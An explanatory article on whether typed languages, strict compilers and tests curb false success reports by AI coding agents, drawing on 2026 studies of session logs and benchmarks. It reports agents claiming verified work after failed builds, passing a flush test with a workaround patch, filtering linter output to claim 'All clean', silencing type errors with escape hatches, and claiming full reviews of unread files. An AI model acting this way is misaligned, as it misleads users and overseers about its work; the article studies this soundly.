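# Static typing, strict compilers and false success in AI coding agents

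## What coding agents, compilers, type checkers and tests do

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until the model ends it. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot are widely used examples. Constantin reported in *GitHub Universe* (2026) that such agents were starting 40% of pull requests in October 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes that developers review before adding them to a shared code base.

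An agent usually finishes by telling its user, in a sentence or two, what it changed and whether the tests pass. Sometimes it reports false success, meaning that it says the work is complete or correct when it is not. The code may not run, or it may run and do the wrong thing. Many developers believe that the choice of language and tools affects how often this happens. They argue that statically typed languages, compilers that reject faulty code, and test suites all give the agent an error to fix before it can plausibly stop. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what each tool returns and who acts on that output.

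### One cycle of an agent

The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, runs the commands in that text, returns their output to the model and ends the run. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to read a file, change one or run a command. After a tool call, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so each new prompt includes the earlier tool calls and their results. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

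Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a short session in which the user asks for a fix to the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model reads the source and test files, edits the source and requests the tests again. All three pass. It then writes a message with no tool call, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now," and the run ends.

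Each command in such a session returns text and an exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure. These are the agent's main evidence that an edit worked. An agent that edits a file without running anything can judge the edit only by reading the code.

Nothing in the cycle guarantees that the last message is true. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for Copilot's command-line agent, calls the harness "purely mechanical" and the model "the decision-maker for when to stop". It adds that the harness makes no hidden calls to check whether the work is complete. Copilot has a separate signal for a completed task, but the model sends that too. In autopilot mode, where no person is watching, if the model stops without sending the signal, the harness inserts a message telling it to keep working and to try to resolve any error before signalling completion. This should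 keep some runs from stopping halfway, but the model can still send the signal when the build is broken.

A harness can also end a run from outside. Anthropic's harness lets users cap the number of passes or the money spent, and a run that hits the cap ends with an error result instead of a report. A stronger control is a binding check, which the harness runs itself and which must pass before the run can end as finished. Claude Code users can build one with hooks, which run their own code at fixed points in the loop, including when the agent finishes. Without a binding check, whether a check runs and how its result is interpreted depend on the model.

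### What each check returns

Source code is text. A compiler translates it ahead of time into something a machine can execute, while an interpreter executes it more directly. Compile time is when the program is translated, and run time is when it runs. A compiler examines the whole program, but a fault that shows up only at run time stays hidden until execution reaches the faulty line, which may be months later.

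Many of the faults that tools can find early concern types. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of customers. With static typing, a tool checks before the program runs that each value has a type its use allows. With dynamic typing, that check happens only when the line that uses the value runs. With gradual typing, programmers declare types for part of the code, and the tool checks that part and leaves the rest unchecked. Type coverage is the share of a code base that has types the checker can use. When coverage is low, a clean result is weak evidence that the code has no type errors.

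Suppose a shop's program adds a delivery charge of 5 to a price, but the price has arrived from a web form as the text "12" instead of the number 12. A static check reports the mismatch before the program runs. Python, which is dynamically typed, runs the program and stops with an error at the addition. JavaScript, also dynamically typed, joins the two values into the text "125" and continues. This is a silent failure, meaning that the code runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. An agent that ran the JavaScript version would get an exit code of zero and output that looks normal unless it looked closely at the price.

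A type checker performs the static check, either as part of a compiler, as in Rust, or as a separate command, such as mypy or Pyrefly for Python. *The compiler and runtime*, a TypeScript tutorial, describes its output as a list of errors, each with a file, line and message, and a non-zero exit code. No output means success. A language server does similar analysis continuously in the background. In an editor, it underlines mistakes as the programmer types and finds every place that uses a given function. Some harnesses connect the model to a language server, so that it receives errors straight after an edit without running a separate command. In *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era*, a 2025 GitHub interview, TypeScript's creator Anders Hejlsberg argues that an agent has no use for a human's editor but "needs the services" behind it, such as those of a language server.

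A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the one the test's author expected. It returns the number of passes and failures, usually with the expected and actual values for each failure, and an exit code. A test can show that an answer is right, but only for the inputs its author thought to include, whereas a type checker can examine every typed line but checks only whether the kinds of values fit together. If the shop's program subtracted the delivery charge instead of adding it, the types would still match and the checker would pass it, but a test with a price of 12 and an expected total of 17 would fail.

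In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026), a long-standing designer of the Rust language, repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. Matsakis adds that type systems can show the absence of bugs but not "the presence of correctness". However, a type system rules out only the kinds of bug its rules describe.

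### Five languages, from lenient to strict

JavaScript is the least strict. It has no type declarations to check, and it often converts a mismatched value where another language would halt, as in the "125" example. Python is somewhat stricter because it halts at the faulty line. Python programmers can also write type declarations (type hints), but the interpreter does not enforce them. Someone has to run a separate tool, such as mypy or Pyrefly, to check them, and Python will start the program even if that tool finds errors.

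TypeScript is JavaScript with optional static types. Its compiler checks the types and then removes them, leaving ordinary JavaScript. By default, it writes runnable JavaScript even when it reports type errors. The `noEmitOnError` setting, which is off by default, stops the compiler from writing output when there are errors. TypeScript's *noEmitOnError* page says it is off because developers may want to see the effect of a change before they have fixed every error. A guide from Strapi (2026), a maker of web software, described this default as still in force in September 2026. *TypeScript's type-independent output* (2016) explains that the generated JavaScript never depends on the types, so the compiler can write the same output whether or not the types agree.

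In practice, the check is often even looser. According to *The compiler and runtime*, TypeScript's own compiler doesn't produce the code that ships in most modern projects. Faster build tools such as Vite and esbuild strip out the types without checking them, and the compiler only checks types, as a separate command. An agent can therefore edit a TypeScript file, build the project and run it without seeing type errors that the separate command would have listed. Programmers can also silence the type checker without fixing the fault by declaring a value as `any`, which passes every check. An ordinary TypeScript project may be more like Python with mypy than like Go or Rust in how well it stops an agent that makes type errors.

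Go and Rust have strict compilers, which produce no runnable program while errors remain. With the shop's faulty addition, an agent would get an error message and no program to run. Go's rules are few and simple, though its compiler rejects even unused variables and imports. It accepts code that tries to use a missing value, and such code crashes at run time. Rust's compiler is stricter. It makes the programmer deal with the possibility of a missing value, and it rejects code that might use memory after releasing it or let two parts of a program change the same data at once without coordination. Rust also has ways around its rules, including `unsafe` blocks, which permit operations the compiler cannot verify.

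This strictness has given Rust programs that compile a reputation for being correct. An article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, says that such a program is "probably correct", but immediately narrows the claim to mean that it has no memory or type errors. Only the narrower claim is defensible, because a Rust program that subtracts the delivery charge instead of adding it still compiles.

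### The claim and the people who make it

The claim that static typing, strict compilers and test suites reduce false success in coding agents combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that these checks catch more of the errors a model makes. The second is that an agent keeps working when, without the check, it would have declared success.

Catching more errors does not necessarily reduce false reports of success. An agent may never run the type checker, may announce success despite an error, or may suppress the error with an escape hatch. Some of the errors a checker catches would also have appeared soon afterward, when the agent started the program. Researchers mostly report a solve rate, the share of tasks whose final code passes the evaluator's tests. This does not measure false reports, because a failure the agent admits lowers the rate as much as one it reports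 as a success.

GitHub has been the most prominent advocate. Its yearly survey of activity on the site, *Octoverse* (2025), reported in October that TypeScript had become the most used language there in August, with about 42,000 more monthly contributors than Python. It attributed the rise partly to a shift towards typed languages "that make agent-assisted coding more reliable in production". The evidence is a count of contributors, and GitHub itself describes the link between the spread of AI tools and the choice of language as a correlation. It also mentions another cause, which is that nearly every major framework for building web pages now sets up new projects in TypeScript by default. Python, which doesn't require types, grew by 49% in the same year, against 67% for TypeScript. These figures show which languages developers choose and don't measure what an agent does after an error.

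In a follow-up, GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025), Cassidy Williams reasons that developers cannot vouch for every line of code if they did not write it all themselves. AI greatly increases the amount of such code, which makes a safety net more valuable. The post cites a finding that 94% of compile errors in model-written code were type errors, but this figure leaves out every fault that compiles. In GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)*, Andrea Griffiths argues that types leave the model fewer ways to go wrong. Declaring a value as text, for example, rules out every operation that does not apply to text. Griffiths also warns that code can pass a type check and still get the business logic wrong, and advises developers to test AI-generated code harder. These arguments all concern catching or avoiding errors. GitHub's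 owner, Microsoft, also develops TypeScript, so the company has a commercial interest in the language it is recommending.

The boldest statement came from Greg Brockman, co-founder and president of OpenAI, who wrote on 2 January 2026 that Rust is a perfect language for agents because "if it compiles it's ~correct". He gave no data, but taken literally, the remark would cover both halves of the claim, since an agent that stopped at a clean build would nearly always be right to stop. Matsakis, who quotes the remark, sees some truth in it and reports the same feeling among users of OCaml and Haskell, two other languages with demanding type systems. He also admits to a bias towards Rust.

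Daniel Szoke, who maintains Rust software at the error-monitoring company Sentry, comes closest to arguing for the agent's persistence in particular. In *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding*, Szoke (2026) argues that code that runs at the first attempt is a weak target, and that the compiler is valuable because it gives the agent specific feedback for its next revision. Irina Nazarova, who runs the software consultancy Evil Martians, reports in *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time* (2026) that Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Simon Willison, co-creator of the Python web framework Django, have also leaned towards typed languages. Nazarova herself is doubtful, as is Yusuke Endoh, a core developer of the dynamically typed language Ruby. Both base their doubts on agent runs in which static types brought no clear advantage.

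## Why a failed build should keep an agent working

Szoke's point that compiler errors give an agent something specific to revise also bears on false success, because of how a run ends. *AI agents love type errors* (2026), a blog post from Encore, a company that sells a framework for server software, makes this argument most directly. An agent keeps making changes until its checks find no more problems, then treats the task as finished. If the checks have missed a mistake, the agent hands it to the user and says the work is done.

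Timing therefore matters more for an agent than for a person. A programmer who releases a bug on Monday may hear about it on Tuesday and fix it, but by then an agent's run is over. Encore's post ranks feedback by when it arrives. A type error comes before the code runs, and a failing test comes seconds or minutes later. An error on a staging server, a private copy of the system for trying out changes, comes only after deployment, and a failure in front of customers may come hours after that. Only the first two arrive while the agent is still working. Of those, Encore prefers the type error because it is more precise. A failing test might show that an order has the wrong total, whereas a type error gives the line where a possibly missing value appears in place of a number.

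Encore's product turns more mistakes into type errors, so the company has an interest in this conclusion. The post contains no measurements, but its reasoning is specific enough to test on a single bug.

### One missed line in four languages

Suppose a shop's program stores a record of each user's name and email address. A developer asks an agent to rename the field `email` to `emailAddress`. The agent changes the definition and nearly all the code that uses it, but misses one line in a separate file that sends receipts.

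Agents plausibly make this kind of mistake. Tratt (2026), in *Local Reasoning for Global Properties*, observes that AI often writes good code for a single function but struggles when the code requires understanding the whole program. Here each edit is trivial, but finding them all is hard. A text search for `email` is of limited help, because the word may also name a form field, a database column and a dozen variables that should stay as they are.

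In JavaScript, the new record and the missed line look like this (the snippets here leave out the lines that connect the files):

```js
// user.js, after the agent's edit
const user = { name: "Ada", emailAddress: "ada@example.com" };

// receipt.js, which the agent missed
console.log("Sending receipt to " + user.email);
```

The program prints `Sending receipt to undefined`, carries on, and exits with code zero. JavaScript raises an error when code calls something that isn't a function, but reading a field that doesn't exist just returns `undefined`, as *The Basics*, the first chapter of the TypeScript handbook, explains. If the real program passes the address to a mail service instead of printing it, the agent may never see the word "undefined".

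The same line in Python, where programmers would write the new name as `email_address`, sits inside a function:

```python
def send_receipt(user: User) -> None:
    print("Sending receipt to " + user.email)
```

When this function runs, Python stops with `AttributeError: 'User' object has no attribute 'email'` and gives the file and line. The agent gets that message only if it does something that sends a receipt. Starting the shop and loading the front page won't do it. And if the program stores its users as dictionaries and fetches the address with `user.get("email")`, Python returns an empty value and raises no error, much as JavaScript does. The type checker mypy finds the fault without running the function:

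```
error: "User" has no attribute "email"  [attr-defined]
```

It can do so because the hint `user: User` declares what kind of record the function receives. By default, mypy skips the body of a function that has no type hints.

TypeScript's version of the function is nearly identical, and its compiler reports this:

```
error TS2339: Property 'email' does not exist on type 'User'.
```

The agent gets that message only if it runs the compiler. Node.js, a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, strips out the types without checking them, according to its *Modules* documentation. Vite and esbuild do the same. An agent that tests its edit with `node receipt.ts` gets `undefined` and an exit code of zero, as it would in plain JavaScript.

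In Rust, the missed line is

```rust
println!("Sending receipt to {}", user.email);
```

and the main lines of the compiler's output are

```
error[E0609]: no field `email` on type `User`
error: aborting due to 1 previous error
```

A failed build produces no new program to run. An older build may still be on the disk, but it doesn't contain the agent's edit. The compiler's output also makes the repair easy. Expected results in Rust's source code show the compiler marking the exact spot as an "unknown field" and naming the field that does exist. Rust's *Error code E0609*, the longer explanation that goes with the message, advises checking the spelling and whether the field exists. When the wrong name is close to a real one, the compiler also prints a corrected line. In Debian's *struct-fields-typo.stderr*, it proposes `foo.bar` in place of `foo.baa`.

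Rust has an advantage here mainly because an agent can't try out its edit without getting the compiler's error message. In TypeScript and Python, the agent can continue without running a type checker, so it gets the message only if it chooses to run one. The quality of the message matters little, since TypeScript and mypy identify the fault about as well as Rust does.

### Four conditions

A renamed field is an unusually favorable example for the argument. In general, a type checker prevents a false report of success only if the fault causes a type error, the checker runs, its output reaches the model before the model stops, and the model then fixes the fault instead of suppressing the error.

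The mistakes a type checker can catch depend on the project as well as the language. TypeScript's handbook describes its strictness settings as more like a dial than a switch. One setting, `strictNullChecks`, makes programmers handle values that may be missing. Another, `noImplicitAny`, reports places where the compiler would otherwise fall back on `any` and stop checking. The same mistake can therefore be an error in one TypeScript project and go unreported in another. Even without type declarations, the compiler can detect a misspelled method name or a comparison that can never be true.

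Issuing a build command is also not enough. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in Java, another language with a strict compiler, in which an agent using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to recreate one missing file of a configuration program. The agent wrote 184 lines and requested a build. The test environment had no network access, so the build tool, Maven, could not fetch a component and stopped before compiling anything. The agent called this "a network resolution issue, not a code problem", reread its own file, and submitted it as "complete and verified against all spec requirements". The file could not compile because it called a method named `nextEntry`, which does not exist (the real one is `getNextEntry`). Agents using Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K3 met the same network failure, found the missing components already stored on the machine, and ran the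 Java compiler directly.

This agent stopped after a failed build, even though it had diagnosed the error correctly. A failed build gives an agent a reason to keep working only if the model treats the failure as a sign that the task is unfinished. Here, the model used the failure to justify skipping the check.

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports a related case in Python. An agent using a small model called Devstral was working on the web framework Django, and it used a name in a function without importing it. The test runner called that function during startup, so it crashed before reaching either of its two test suites. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. In three other attempts at the same task, agents using a Qwen model also broke the test runner's startup, but they finished without claiming success. A static check would have reported the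 undefined name immediately, but it might not have changed the first agent's claim, because that agent had already ignored one sign that nothing had worked.

The output also has to reach the agent while it is still working. Many teams run their checks on a remote server after the agent has proposed its change, so the agent sees an error only if somebody starts a new run. A language server avoids that delay where the harness provides one, but *In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, August 2025) noted that most agent tools had no access to one. Ronacher, who likes both Rust and TypeScript, could not tell whether agents did better in TypeScript than in plain JavaScript, though the types seemed to do no harm.

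Finally, an agent's repair may remove the error without fixing the bug. Encore concedes that agents sometimes use an escape hatch. In the shop's TypeScript, changing `user.email` to `(user as any).email` gets rid of the error, but the receipt still goes to `undefined`. Encore argues that a reviewer can search the change for `as any`, or an automatic rule can forbid it, while a silent failure leaves no such trace. This only helps a developer who reads the change or sets up the rule, not one who relies on the agent's closing message. An agent can also get past the compiler without an escape hatch, even in Rust, by adding an empty `email` field back to the record or by sending the receipt to `user.name`, which is text, like an address.

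When the harness sends every build error back, models seem to clear nearly all of them. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), from Huawei and two Chinese universities, tested eight models on 153 tasks in ArkTS, a stricter relative of TypeScript for phone apps. If a project failed to build, the harness returned the compiler's output to the model for up to five rounds of repair. Depending on the model, 59% to 88% of projects built at the first attempt and 95% to 100% built by the end, so the repair rounds cleared 87% to 100% of the initial failures. The benchmark did not include runs without the compiler's messages, and it counted a project as built whether the model had repaired a fault or worked around it. The results are therefore better evidence that agents can get code to compile than that they fix the underlying faults.

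### The argument as a formula

The conditions combine into a simple estimate. Let d be the probability that an agent's first version is defective, and t the share of defects that types can reveal. Let r be the probability that the checker runs and its output reaches the model in time, and k the probability that the model then repairs the fault properly. Suppose also that the agent reports success whenever nothing objects, and that a silenced error counts as nothing objecting. The checker then rescues a share t × r × k of the defective versions, and the rest end in false success:

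probability of false success = d(1 − trk)

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts interact. If d = 0.4, t = 0.3 and k = 0.9, an agent that always runs the checker (r = 1) falsely reports success with probability 0.4 × (1 − 0.27) = 0.292. Without a checker the probability is 0.4, so the checker removes just over a quarter of the false reports. If the agent runs the checker in only one run out of ten (r = 0.1), the probability is 0.389, and the benefit almost disappears even though the language, the types and the model's skill at repair haven't changed. In the renamed-field example, Rust helped mainly by pushing r close to 1.

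Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the effect of the others. With t at 0.3, the probability is still 0.28 even if the checker always runs and always leads to a proper repair. Doubling t to 0.6, with r at 1 and k still at 0.9, lowers it to 0.184. Brockman's remark that Rust code is roughly correct if it compiles implies that t is close to 1. That claim is much stronger than the claim that Rust agents always see their compiler errors, and it needs evidence more than any other part of the argument.

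A type checker prevents less false success when tests also run, because tests find many of the same faults. Suppose tests always run, the agent properly repairs everything they catch, and they catch 80% of the defects types can reveal and 50% of the others. Without a type checker, the defects types could have revealed contribute 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 to false success, and the others contribute 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14, for a total of 0.164. Adding a checker that always runs cuts the 0.024 to 0.0024 but doesn't change the 0.14, so the total falls to 0.142.

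| How often the checker runs | False success without tests | False success with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.400 | 0.164 |
| One run in ten | 0.389 | 0.162 |
| Every run | 0.292 | 0.142 |

On these made-up figures, the checker is five times as useful to an agent without tests as to one with them, because tests catch some of the same errors. Any test that sends a receipt and checks the address, for example, would expose the shop's missed line in all four languages, though the Rust compiler would catch it first. The measured difference between a typed and an untyped language could therefore be large or small depending on how good the tests were, even if the type systems stayed the same. Tratt, who makes a living from programming languages, thinks there isn't much evidence that they have a profound effect on software reliability. Either a low t or a large overlap between the checker and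 the tests would produce that result.

The formula ignores that real changes often contain several defects and that a repair can introduce a new one. An agent may also admit that it failed to repair a fault, in which case the run fails but the report is true. If agents always admitted this, the figure of 0.292 would fall to 0.28. The formula also assumes that agents report success whenever no check fails. This assumption matters much more, because it rules out any effect of a passing check on what the agent claims.

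### What types cannot express

The size of t depends on which properties of a program a type system can express. Matsakis concludes in his October 2026 post that neither tests nor types are enough, and he argues that tests fall even further short when agents write the code. He describes running a few tests that look great and then one that goes badly wrong, in a way he could not have imagined, because the agent had missed the logic he was trying to express. Agents can produce faults that a test's author would not think to look for.

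Types can catch some of these faults. The renamed-field example involves only correct field names, which Matsakis treats as one of the simpler things types can check. Rust's rules also cover resources such as network connections. A Rust program closes a connection automatically when the value that owns it goes out of scope, so an agent cannot introduce a bug by forgetting to close it.

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) explains the limits of such rules. Some properties, such as type safety and the absence of memory errors, are universal, meaning that every program should have them. Others are specific to one program, such as a rule that each voter may vote only once. A language can refuse to compile any program that might break a universal property, but its designers can't anticipate the rules specific to each program. Developers can sometimes get the compiler to check a rule of their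 own, for instance by giving email addresses a different type from names, so that code that sends a receipt to `user.name` no longer compiles. This raises t, but only when a developer thinks to do it.

Other faults escape because the relevant code is inside a piece of text. Programs usually talk to databases in a separate language, SQL, which they often store as ordinary strings. Suppose the agent also renames the column in the shop's database and misses this line:

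```rust
let query = "SELECT email FROM users WHERE id = $1";
```

Rust's compiler catches the old field name in one file but misses it in another, where `email` appears inside a SQL query, because the query is a valid string. The fault appears only when the program sends the query and the database rejects it, with an error such as PostgreSQL's `column "email" does not exist`. TypeScript has the same problem with data from outside the program. If another service still sends records with the old field name, code that declares them as `User` will compile, but the declaration has no effect when the program runs, and `emailAddress` is `undefined`.

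Encore considers such faults common in server software and gives examples that compile and pass their tests. For example, an agent may schedule a daily job inside the program itself, and the job then runs twice a day once a second copy of the program is running. Encore's remedy is to give queues, databases and calls between services their own types, so that a message with the wrong fields causes a compile error. Logic errors can still get through. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a practitioner's account of using small models for coding, mentions a session in which an agent rebuilt an existing feature and left some of its data permanently out of date, while the type checker reported no errors. The author's only record of the session is an account written at the time.

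In *OpenHarmony Bench*, nearly every project built after the repair rounds, but only 48% to 58% of the tasks worked when the researchers installed the apps and operated them automatically. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, every project built and 52% of the tasks worked. Across the eight models, 40% to 48% of all tasks ended with an app that compiled but did not do what the task required. These figures show how often an agent would have been wrong to call its work finished after a clean build. They are not rates of false success, because the benchmark did not measure what the agents reported.

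One response is to write more of the requirements formally and have the agent prove that the code meets them. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, a second post from the same month, welcomes such tools but sees several obstacles. Somebody has to write the formal statement, which is tedious even for simple accounting rules. Proofs take time, and people won't wait for one if the delay would be worse than a mistake. And some requirements are hard to formalize at all. Matsakis's example is a rule that a warning must appear prominently on every relevant form, since "prominent" has no obvious mathematical definition.

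For requirements like these, Matsakis proposes that the agent write an evidence file containing its reasons for believing the code meets the requirement and a list of the functions and tests it relied on. An automatic check then confirms that the file exists and that the listed items still match the code. If one of those functions changes later, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. This makes it harder for an agent to ignore a requirement, but the check doesn't test whether the reasons are good, so an agent that sincerely misreads the requirement can write a neat justification and pass. To address this, he suggests having other agents reread the reasons over time, which might eventually correct a false report but wouldn't prevent it.

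### A passing build as grounds for a false report

If agents stop when their checks find no more errors, a clean build might make a false report more likely. An agent with no checks to run might reread its code or tell the user that it had not tested the change. After a clean build, it can truthfully report that the build passed, and the user may take that as proof that the whole task is done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes such a case, in which an agent's work passed a build and the agent announced that "All changes are in place".

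Gao shows how a check can pass for the wrong reason. Programs often hold output back for a moment before sending it on, and a `flush` command sends it immediately. In one part of Django this command did nothing, and the agents had to repair it. In two runs, agents with a Qwen model left the command broken and instead made the program flush after every write. The official test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text, and then checked only whether a flush had happened at some point, so the extra flushes satisfied it. Both times the agents claimed a fix, although the command still did nothing and their change caused a crash with some kinds of output that had worked before. The two runs produced the same patch, so they amount to one example. Agents with the Devstral model passed the same test with a correct repair, so the good and bad patches got the same test result.

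In a separate experiment, Gao gave models records of test results and asked what the results established. The models delivered 122 verdicts, all of them correct. But in 11 of the 128 responses requested, the model got the facts right and claimed more than the test had covered. A coding agent makes the same mistake when it concludes from a passing build that the task is complete.

None of this shows that the agents would have been more careful without the passing check. Suppose that some agents with defective code would admit they were unsure if they had no checker, and that a clean result removes all such doubts. With the invented figures used earlier, the formula implies that a checker that always runs would increase false success only if more than 27% of agents with defective code would have admitted doubt without it. The share admitting doubt might be high for a cautious model and close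 to zero for a confident one. The Java agent in Wu and colleagues' benchmark belongs at the confident end, since it described its file as verified without a successful build.

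## How often agents report success their work does not support

How often agents falsely report success limits how many false reports a check can prevent. Several groups of researchers measured this frequency in 2026. Some read the logs of real sessions, and others gave agents tasks and compared each report with what the agent had done. Their rates vary from about a seventh to four fifths, largely because the groups counted different things.

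### Reports from real sessions

The most direct evidence comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which Wenhao Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft published in November 2026. They used SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent session logs that developers agreed to publish. Each log contains the conversation, the agent's commands and their output, so a reader can compare what the agent reported with what it had seen.

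Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each where they could. After they excluded reports that were not about the agent's work and some they could not classify, 435 remained. One author checked each report against the part of the log preceding it, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the log or went beyond what the log established, but not merely because the agent had run no test. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of those, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

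This figure is not quite a rate of false success, because a report that miscounts some files is among the 162 even if the agent finished the task. The study does not sort the 162 by kind of claim. If the log was not enough to determine whether a claim was true, the report counted toward the total but not the 162, so the real share may be higher. The developers were early adopters working on public code, and Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of these reports, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

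The study also collected a separate set of claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 that could be classified from the logs, 235 (69.3%) overstated success. Some misreported a number, an action or a check result (13.3%), credited work to the wrong file or version (8.3%), or gave a faulty technical explanation (12.4%). A few claims fit more than one category. Since a user had to notice each error, the set probably overrepresents failures that are easy to see, such as a feature that still doesn't work.

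In 110 of the overstatements, the agent said everything was done when some part was missing. In 71, it promised behavior in a situation the code didn't handle. In the remaining 56, it took a limited check or a completed step as proof that the whole feature worked.

### Real checks behind false reports

One of those 56 claims concerned a plugin for OpenCode, itself a coding agent, which was hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested loading it on its own, with a stand-in for OpenCode's real services. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that startup would no longer hang, but it hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate report would have included the test result, the use of a stand-in, and a note that startup in OpenCode still had to be checked.

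In another case, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that creates them and said the tables would exist before anything queried them. After a restart, the same errors came back. The routine discarded any piece of SQL that began with a comment, and every piece did. A type checker would probably have passed this code, because the calls were valid and the SQL was an ordinary string.

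A passing build can lead to the same mistake. In the "All changes are in place" case, the user asked for a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form and the server code behind it, and the build succeeded. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes, which are valid code and so compiled without errors. Yang and colleagues class this as overstated completeness.

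Sometimes an agent runs a suitable check but filters out the result. One agent ran Biome, which checks JavaScript and TypeScript for mistakes and untidy formatting, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It saw that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported "All clean." Biome can print that summary even when it has found errors, and a later run found a formatting error. By filtering the output, the agent had lowered r, the probability in the earlier formula that a check's output reaches the model.

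A strict compiler is little help to an agent that can't run it on the system where the error occurs. In one case involving Rust, an agent reported that it had pushed a fix for a failing `cargo check`, the command that checks Rust code without building a program. After further repairs, the user replied that the check was "still failing in CI", the remote server that runs the project's checks. The failure occurred on Windows, and the agent had apparently been working on another system, since the user offered to move the session to a Windows machine.

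False reports also take up the user's time. After a challenge, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.29 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.57 minutes).

### How often developers object

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a much larger collection of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. About a quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The agents included Cursor, Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find every episode in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and then to discard those that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

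Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,600. Typically the agent claimed that a button worked or a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. This percentage is a share of complaints, so it can't be compared with the 37% of reports in the other study. It also misses false reports that developers believed and never complained about. The two studies aren't independent, because both use SWE-chat and Yang and colleagues found their admitted claims by starting from passages Tang and colleagues had already labeled.

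The share of episodes involving inaccurate self-reporting rose over the period, even as the total number of episodes per user message fell. The share could have risen without agents making more false reports if other problems declined faster. The rise was not statistically significant when editor and command-line sessions were analyzed separately. Self-reporting problems make up a larger share of complaints in command-line sessions (26.66%) than in editor sessions (20.36%), and command-line sessions became more common late in the period, which may explain part of the trend.

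In the 1,504 episodes where the log shows how the problem ended, agents corrected only 2.99% of the problems without being told. They corrected 20.21% of malformed commands, wrong file paths and similar slips, a difference Tang and colleagues attribute to immediate feedback from the tools. This fits the argument that compiler errors keep an agent working, but a wrong path may be easier to fix than a misunderstood request, and 2.99% of 1,504 is only about 45 episodes.

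### Benchmarks that check reports against actions

In a benchmark, researchers know what the agent should have done and don't have to wait for a user to notice a problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five long but feasible reviewing tasks, such as auditing the 100 files of a billing service or checking 240 mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fit within each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model, a generous standard.

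Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of the 774, they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they did not mention the gap. These misleading reports make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Each model had 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40 because it refused the three tasks involving code.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
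|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
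| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. But the researchers made the tasks large because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. Their rates therefore apply to work that is tedious to do thoroughly, and everyday rates could be much lower.

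In a follow-up experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents or forbade it. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. These figures imply that misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 30% of all runs, because agents completed more reviews. A compiler could similarly reduce false success by helping agents finish more of the work, without making their reports on the rest more honest.

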